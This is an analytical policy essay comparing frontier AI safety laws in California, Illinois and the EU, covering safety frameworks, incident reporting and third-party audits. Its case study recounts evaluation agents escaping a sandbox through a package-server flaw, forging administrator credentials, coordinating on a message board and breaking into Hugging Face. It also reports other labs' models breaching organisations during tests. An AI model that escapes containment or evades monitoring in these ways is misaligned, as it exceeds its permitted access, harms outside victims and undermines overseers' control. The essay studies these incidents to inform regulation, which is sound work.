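A large developer in California must publish its framework on its website. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Under the Code, the European Commission's AI Office gets the unredacted framework and the public gets at most a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its EU framework.

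With each new model, a large developer in California must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. That ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework could still break the law.

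SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year and to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The developer doesn't need permission to make the change, and the law sets no standard for what counts as an adequate justification. Because the developer can publish the new text after it takes effect, outsiders may spend up to a month reading a version that no longer applies. The Code requires signatories to log how and why each update changed the framework and to send updates to the AI Office within five business days.

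### The argument for letting companies write the standard

Companies know more than governments about how their models work and fail. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, add that legislators face a dilemma about evidence. Acting early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting for more evidence may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices, making them disclose the evidence, and letting government bodies verify it. The law could also build on existing practice, since the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, although their reporting was inconsistent.

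That history also suggests that the law requires little change from developers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. By Downs and colleagues' measure, this is shallow cooperation, at least at first.

Making a framework enforceable in court may weaken its commitments. Each precise sentence is one that a developer could be found to have violated, so a careful lawyer will prefer words that commit the company to less. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to applying "appropriate safety mitigations" that bring risks to "acceptable levels". The framework also describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The wording may be honest, because the science of measuring these risks is immature, but an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken such a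 promise.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI maintains the Preparedness Framework alongside its legal framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Similarly, in December 2025 Anthropic described a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation may encourage companies to promise more than they would if every promise were enforceable. It also means the promises the public knows best may not be legally binding.

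### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, according to the company's page on the policy, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026).

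SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks and did not prevent Anthropic from changing its scaling policy. Anthropic's framework under that law was a separate compliance document, so the law's amendment procedure didn't obviously apply to the scaling policy. If it had applied, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new text with a justification.

There is a reasonable case for the change, since the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, and a pledge that a company doesn't intend to keep is worse than none. But the new condition is harder to check, because outsiders can't easily tell how large Anthropic's lead is or how large a lead the company would consider significant. The episode also shows why compliance is hard to measure, since a company that drops a demanding promise before having to keep it won't be recorded as breaking it.

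The enforcement school would expect this from companies in a race. A pause rule that bound every rival would remove much of the reason for the exception, but a framework that a company writes for itself can't bind its rivals.

Barring companies from changing their frameworks would be a poor remedy, because they also rewrite them after learning something alarming. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. A legislature could let companies tighten a framework at once but require public notice before they weaken it. Somebody would then have to decide which changes weaken it, and a rewrite as broad as Anthropic's would probably tighten some parts and weaken others.

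### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level, which protect against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

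OpenAI's own documents support part of the allegation. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards for High cybersecurity capability include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. This wording covers OpenAI's own use of the model, which is easy to overlook because the allegation is about a release. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI disclosed that it was using the model internally. It had been monitoring such use for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

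In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, and one could read that condition into the safeguards if they are a response to that risk. But the list of safeguards itself is unconditional. OpenAI's reading also means the cybersecurity entry adds little, because a separate table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an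 AI policy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The critics probably have the better reading, though OpenAI's isn't absurd.

Even if OpenAI is right about the text, someone still has to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The evidence in its system card is mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber scenarios. But OpenAI's own cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

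OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied on either reading.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 binds a company to the document that serves as its framework under the statute. If the Frontier Governance Framework already had that role in February 2026, breaching the Preparedness Framework wouldn't automatically breach SB 53. OpenAI's reply, as Nolan reported it, disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but didn't deny that it was binding. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

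Publication let outsiders compare the system card with the framework and make their objection public within five days. But the dispute also exposed a weakness in the amendment step. OpenAI presented its note as an explanation of what the text had always meant, and a company that only explains its framework doesn't have to follow the procedure for changing it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before release. In similar insurance disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous policy against the insurer that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, although adding one would give companies a reason to write clearly.

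### What an outsider can verify

The table ranks five duties that SB 53 places on large developers, starting with the easiest to check.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it is on the website and covers the ten topics | Passages the company has blacked out |
| Publish a report with each new model | Whether it appeared by the release date with the required items | Whether its summaries are accurate |
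| Publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days | How the new text differs from a saved copy of the old one | When the company made the change, and changes in practice that leave the text alone |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | For the public, almost nothing; the state can check what arrives | The contents, which are exempt from public records requests |
| Follow the framework | Whatever the company or an insider discloses | Most of the conduct, and what the company takes disputed words to mean |

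The duties to publish a framework and a release report come closest to equipment rules because anyone can check at any time whether the documents are there, and a missing release report is obvious on the day the model comes out. But segregated ballast tanks kept oil out of ballast water whatever the crew wanted, whereas a published framework reduces risk only if people inside the company act on it.

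Among the measures that could reduce harm directly, security controls for a model's weights look most like equipment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs. An inspector could confirm on any working day that these were in place. SB 53 requires developers to describe their security practices and follow them, but lets them choose the controls. A legislature could instead name a few required controls, as MARPOL did with tanks. Port officials could see a tank when the ship came in, but an inspector would need the right to access the company's systems to check these controls.

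## Reports that developers make about themselves

Outsiders usually have to ask the company that ran a training run what happened during it. The frontier AI laws therefore start, like most regimes, by requiring companies to report on themselves. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, argues that incident reports should be mandatory because companies know more about the technology than governments do and are reluctant to disclose serious events. Reports of real incidents can also help settle arguments about which risks deserve attention.

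Self-reporting has often failed when a report could only hurt the person making it. Tanker captains had little reason to write illegal discharges in their own record books, and the Soviet Union falsified its whaling figures for decades.

Suppose a company has just discovered an incident that nobody else knows about. Write *r* for what it loses by reporting, including penalties, lawsuits and bad publicity. Write *s* for what it loses if someone exposes the incident later, and *q* for the probability that someone does. A company that looks only to its own interest will report if

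*r* < *q* × *s*.

Confidentiality and protection from punishment lower *r*. Victims, employees and inspectors who might reveal the incident raise *q*. A clear rule about which events must be reported also helps, because a company has less to lose from staying silent if it can plausibly argue that an event didn't count. All of this assumes that the company knows about the incident, and a frontier AI developer may not.

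### How US aviation gets pilots to report mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of mistakes and hazards since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set it up after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in the industry weren't sharing information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the US pilots' association. Reporting is voluntary and open to anyone, including bystanders.

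The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA deletes the details that could identify the reporter, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, as Air Facts Journal explains. According to NASA, the analysts who read the reports are not allowed to hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

Confidentiality wouldn't help a pilot whom an air traffic controller had already seen break a rule, so the FAA also offers a waiver of punishment. It may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, which extends the scheme to drone operators, lists them:

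- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have been.

The waiver helps only a pilot who might get caught anyway, because the FAA can't use the report itself. A pilot who has strayed off course often can't tell whether anyone noticed, so filing a report is an easy precaution. AOPA notes that pilots often file for this reason. Because the last condition includes the words "should have been", a pilot can't gain extra time by not paying attention.

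The scheme doesn't protect people who report accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports to the relevant agencies with the reporter's name attached. This makes sense, because a crash is hard to hide and investigators will learn of it without offering anyone immunity. The scheme offers immunity to get information about near misses, which the government would otherwise probably never receive. Pilots' readiness to file suggests that the offer works, although it can't show how many mistakes still go unreported.

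The FAA has a similar policy for companies. According to its guidance, it forgoes civil penalties when an airline or manufacturer detects its own violation and promptly discloses and corrects it. A frontier developer is more like these companies than like a pilot, because the regulator knows who it is and its reports are usually useful because they lead to a repair.

### What the AI laws require

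The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and Illinois's SB 315, which the National Law Review summarises, both require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 (not yet in force) | EU AI Act |
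|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model against its developer | Broadly the same four events | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from learning facts that make an incident reasonable to believe | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
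| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | Nothing that the summary of the law mentions | No duty to publish the reports |

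The Illinois deadline is shorter than California's and starts earlier, once the facts point to an incident, even if the company hasn't finished its internal investigation. In California the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. Neither state has an equivalent of aviation's "should have been aware" standard, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time, and if it never notices an incident, the deadline never starts.

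California exempts the reports from public records requests, but the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services must leave names out of its yearly report and combine the incidents. Because the law covers only a handful of companies, readers may still guess which company an incident involved, or the office may have to remove so much that the report is of little use.

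SB 53 gives developers no immunity for reporting an incident promptly. Its good-faith exemption doesn't cover the incident or any breach of the safety framework that the report reveals. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report and the same maximum for failing to follow its framework. A developer that reports an incident to avoid the first penalty could therefore expose itself to the second. Illinois departs further from the aviation model by sending reports directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue.

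This severity is defensible for incidents that kill or injure people. Few voters would accept a company escaping punishment for a disaster because it reported it on time, and aviation regulators don't forgive accidents either. The severity is harder to defend when a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone. The developer may be the only one who ever knows about such an event, and of the events these laws cover, it is the closest to a near miss. Waiving penalties for developers that promptly disclose and correct the problem, as the FAA does for companies, would probably bring in more of these reports, but the state would be unable to punish some cases that it otherwise could have.

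California requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois will require similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

These summaries are the state's only regular source of information about models the public never sees. But they describe what the company thinks might happen rather than what has happened, and they leave out any danger the company's assessment missed. The state also has to decide what to do with the information it receives. Singer, Bateman and colleagues count the way California sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape its management of AI risk for years.

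### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is the best-documented test of these duties so far. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. They got out mainly through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and broke in to look for them. Mission Local reported that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that found a shared message board joined the attack.

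The chronology below comes mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
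| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, responders find that agents have had administrator control of it | OpenAI's responders, who tell the software's maker about the flaw the next day |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations, and agents reach the internet again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's report shows |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects and contains an attacker it can't identify |
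| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but still without a culprit |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI doesn't yet suspect its own models |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI, which sees no connection with Hugging Face at first |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognises them | Both companies |
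| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

Hugging Face said in a notice on 16 July that it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reuters found that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

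The California Attorney General, who has since sued OpenAI, states that by the company's own account it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report is slightly more favourable to the company, since OpenAI's own tool raised an alarm on 19 July. But that alarm concerned a later attempt by agents to take over OpenAI's infrastructure, which had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to recognise the connection. On either account, OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

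OpenAI told the victim on the day it connected the attack to its models, and told the public the next day. Most of the delay came before then. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and 55 days after Artifactory was first used successfully to reach the internet.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to review the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the warnings of May, June and early July, and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened. The public therefore relies largely on OpenAI for information about what it knew and when.

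### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm that the attack apparently didn't cause. Theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control, but nobody has reported an injury.

Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. The attack matches part of that definition, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But the harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The agents took credentials, private code and some data. Data can count as property under the law, but no published account puts the loss near $1 billion.

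The remaining alternative, which doesn't require harm, covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents subverted OpenAI's controls by getting around the barriers between the sandbox and the internet. It is less clear whether they did so by deception. Exploiting a software flaw is more like breaking in than lying. But the agents also forged administrator credentials that Artifactory accepted as genuine, and stored a file of their own under the name of a trusted one. A court could reasonably call that deceptive, although it might also hold that deceiving a server isn't the same as deceiving a developer.

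The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out deception against the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, tested whether models could break into assigned targets. The article itself points out that nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox. Some of the earlier conduct also happened in ordinary training. On 8 May, for example, an agent trying to complete a spreadsheet attacked Artifactory because it couldn't open the linked files.

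The hardest part to judge is whether the attack increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperated to break into another company and gained control over several of its systems in under 13 hours, which makes a billion-dollar cyberattack easier to imagine. OpenAI could answer that the main model was a research prototype it never meant to release, and that the test had removed protections its products have. SB 53 doesn't specify what to compare the risk with. The attack probably qualifies as an increase over what the developer previously believed the risk to be, but compared with the danger that already existed, it may have revealed a risk without increasing it.

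California's officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI published the technical details about forged credentials 16 days later, though the state may have known more than the public did when Snow spoke. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Politico also concluded that the attack fell outside the law. But LawAI wrote that the answer "seems far from clear" under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

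LawAI's caution seems right for the deception clause, but the uncertainty is itself a defect, because a company facing a close question about its own conduct will usually decide that it needn't report. In this case, the state agreed that it didn't need to. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

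If the clause had applied, the deadline would have depended on what OpenAI had "discovered". Counting from 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out its role in the attack, it would have had until 4 August. Counting from 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory, it would have had until 20 July, so even a report on this earlier incident could have arrived a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour limit like Illinois's would have required that report by 8 July, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

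The European rules fit the attack better. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of their model's involvement, and it doesn't require an injury. The rules may not cover unreleased models, because the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI's research prototype did most of the damage, but the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was already selling a version of that model.

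### Detection comes before reporting

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* also quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. The Commission had just sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

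A regulator that relies on companies' reports can't tell a company that is hiding an incident from one that hasn't noticed it. Penalties and immunity can influence the first company. They have little effect on the second unless it expects consequences for failing to notice, and it avoids those consequences if the reporting deadline starts only when it discovers the incident.

Anthropic also took a long time to disclose incidents. On 30 July it said that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The earliest cases became public about three months after they happened. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which probably prompted Anthropic to search its records.

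The California Attorney General states in a complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "losing control". It doesn't show that OpenAI is more dangerous than a rival that reports no such events, since the rival may not be looking for them. KQED made this point in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

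The chance that someone else will expose an incident depends heavily on the victim. Hugging Face was able to detect an intrusion and willing to announce it. A smaller organisation might have missed the attack or kept quiet, and if agents escape without damaging anyone, there may be no victim to notice. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state, but an outsider who sees an attack may be unable to tell whose model carried it out, and Hugging Face didn't know for a week.

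OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools picked up signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise at the beginning of July that agents were using a message board or what it meant. The signs were also easy to misread, because an evaluation that asks models to hack will produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

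OpenAI also claims that its product safeguards would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company could have detected the behaviour but wasn't using those safeguards in its research environment. That would be better for regulators than a problem nobody can solve, though the claim is OpenAI's own.

A duty to monitor would therefore have to come before the duty to report. SB 53 contains only a weak monitoring duty. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow that framework. Because "critical safety incident" is defined so narrowly, a company could comply without watching for agents that escape and injure nobody. In August, OpenAI requested changes to SB 53 that included a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California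 to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

Such a requirement could oblige developers to log every outside connection from a test environment and to have serious alerts reviewed within a fixed number of hours by someone with the authority to stop a run. An inspector could check the logs and the staffing at any time. It would be harder to judge whether the reviewer had understood the alert, which is where OpenAI's process failed on 27 June. Borrowing aviation's "should have been aware" standard would help, because a company that misread an alarm could no longer argue that its deadline hadn't started.

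## Audits, official evaluations and whistleblowers

A company is more likely to report an incident if it expects someone else to reveal it. Information can come not only from victims but also from reviewers, government testers, evaluators who work inside the company and the company's own employees, and each group sees something different.

| Source | What it can see | What it usually misses | Who controls its access |
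|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Whether the company did what its safety framework promises | Whether the framework is good enough | The company, within any limits the law sets |
| Technical evaluation by a public body | What a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail | How staff train the model and use it internally; changes made after the test | Mostly the company, by agreement |
| Evaluator inside the company | Training, internal use and decisions while they are happening | Whatever the agreement leaves out | The company |
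| Employee who reports | The employee's own work, including things nobody wrote down | The work of other teams | Nobody, but the employer can retaliate |

### How a compliance review works

A compliance review checks whether a developer does what its safety framework promises. A developer with a weak framework could pass that review and still fail an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework's promises, and the way the developer carries them out, are enough to control the risk.

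In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning was serious, but it didn't find that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

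*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how outside reviewers could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper deals with voluntary reviews, which only Anthropic and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission at the time. An audit required by law raises the same choices.

The company first needs a reviewer, and no single type of firm has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms know how to audit and protect secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but had never carried out a compliance review. Law firms can offer attorney-client privilege, which may keep sensitive findings confidential, but this may undermine a review meant to inform outsiders. Homewood and colleagues suggest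 combining firms, for example by having an accounting firm subcontract the technical work to an evaluation firm.

The reviewer then needs evidence, which the paper sorts into four tiers:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, shows how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how it puts those intentions into practice.
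- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and following a process from start to finish.
- Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests of the models.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, shows why the tier matters. A reviewer would have learned from structural evidence who was responsible for incidents, and presumably from procedural evidence that monitoring tools sent alerts to on-call staff. But the reviewer would probably have had to trace that alert through the logs and interview the people who handled it to learn why they had let the run continue.

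Reviewers also have to turn the framework's promises into something they can check. Grading each promise as written takes the least work, but when a promise is vague, the grade depends on the reviewer's opinion. Homewood and colleagues' main alternative is a control framework, which breaks a promise into objectives and then into specific controls that are either in place or not. One objective might be to keep the company's safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. Their sample controls include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls.

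In effect, a control framework replaces one vague rule with several small equipment rules. It might have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to write down beforehand whether High cyber capability alone triggered the misalignment safeguards. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls, so the company can choose ones that are easy to meet. It can also appoint two safety-case monitors who do very little monitoring.

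The paper combines these choices, and others about publication and consequences, into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
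| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

Homewood and colleagues think a leading company could manage either of the first two packages in its first review. The minimalist package would give outsiders almost no information, and it might do harm if people took the announcement of a review as proof of good conduct. A weakness of yearly reviews is that staff may behave better when they know one is coming. Tying reviews to model releases would bring out that better behaviour when the risk is highest, but a review might then delay a release, which companies would resist.

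Reviews take money and management time, but companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford them. Security is a harder problem, because a reviewer who learns how a company protects its model weights becomes a target for thieves. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this danger by having reviewers read documents on site and by recording which files they open. Employees may also withhold information from reviewers, either because they fear retaliation or because evidence that the company knew about a danger could later help prove negligence.

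### Audits required by law

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the National Law Review. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. It must assess the company's internal controls and judge whether the company is in "substantial compliance" with the law. Because the law obliges developers to follow their own frameworks, the audit also covers whether they have done so. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, which is more than even the comprehensive package would give the public. However, because the standard is only "substantial" compliance, an auditor could still pass a company that has broken some of its promises.

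California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit, and neither do the two laws on AI auditing that the state adopted in September 2026. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. It explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible.

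The companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates people who audit whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits. They may not audit their own work, or assign to an audit anyone who was materially responsible for the audited matter at the company in the previous 12 months. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company while working on the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature removed that ban, so an auditor can apparently accept a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

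AB 1405 requires auditors to describe whatever they couldn't assess and any important gaps in their access. This should make a superficial audit easier to recognise, but only for people who can read the auditor's report. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

In both states, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. California bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

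### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system and kept the rest on the old one.

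Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

The results under the old system were largely made up. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

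The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The reduction was modest, but it shows that better information can change how audited companies behave, at least where a regulator can act on that information. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

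### What carries over to a few developers and a few auditors

Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't depend on having many firms. Illinois will require large frontier developers to pay fees to the state from January 2027. The state could also charge them for audits and pay the auditors itself.

Random assignment would achieve much less with frontier AI developers than it did in Gujarat, where an auditor who offended one plant had hundreds of other possible clients. If there are only five or six developers and about as many qualified auditors, every auditor can expect to meet each company again soon and could lose other work by writing a harsh report. Auditors also aren't interchangeable, since an expert on biological weapons can't do the work of an expert on computer security. Homewood and colleagues warn that the desire to keep a large client is strongest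 when the market is concentrated or the auditor is small. A Big Four firm could more easily afford to lose a developer's audit, but it may also want to sell that developer other services.

Companies and regulators also hire from the same small group of experts. The contributors to Singer, Bateman and colleagues' report on carrying out SB 53 include one who has since joined Anthropic, another who has joined OpenAI and a third who now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves are not improper, but they show that a strict rule on past and future employers would be hard to satisfy.

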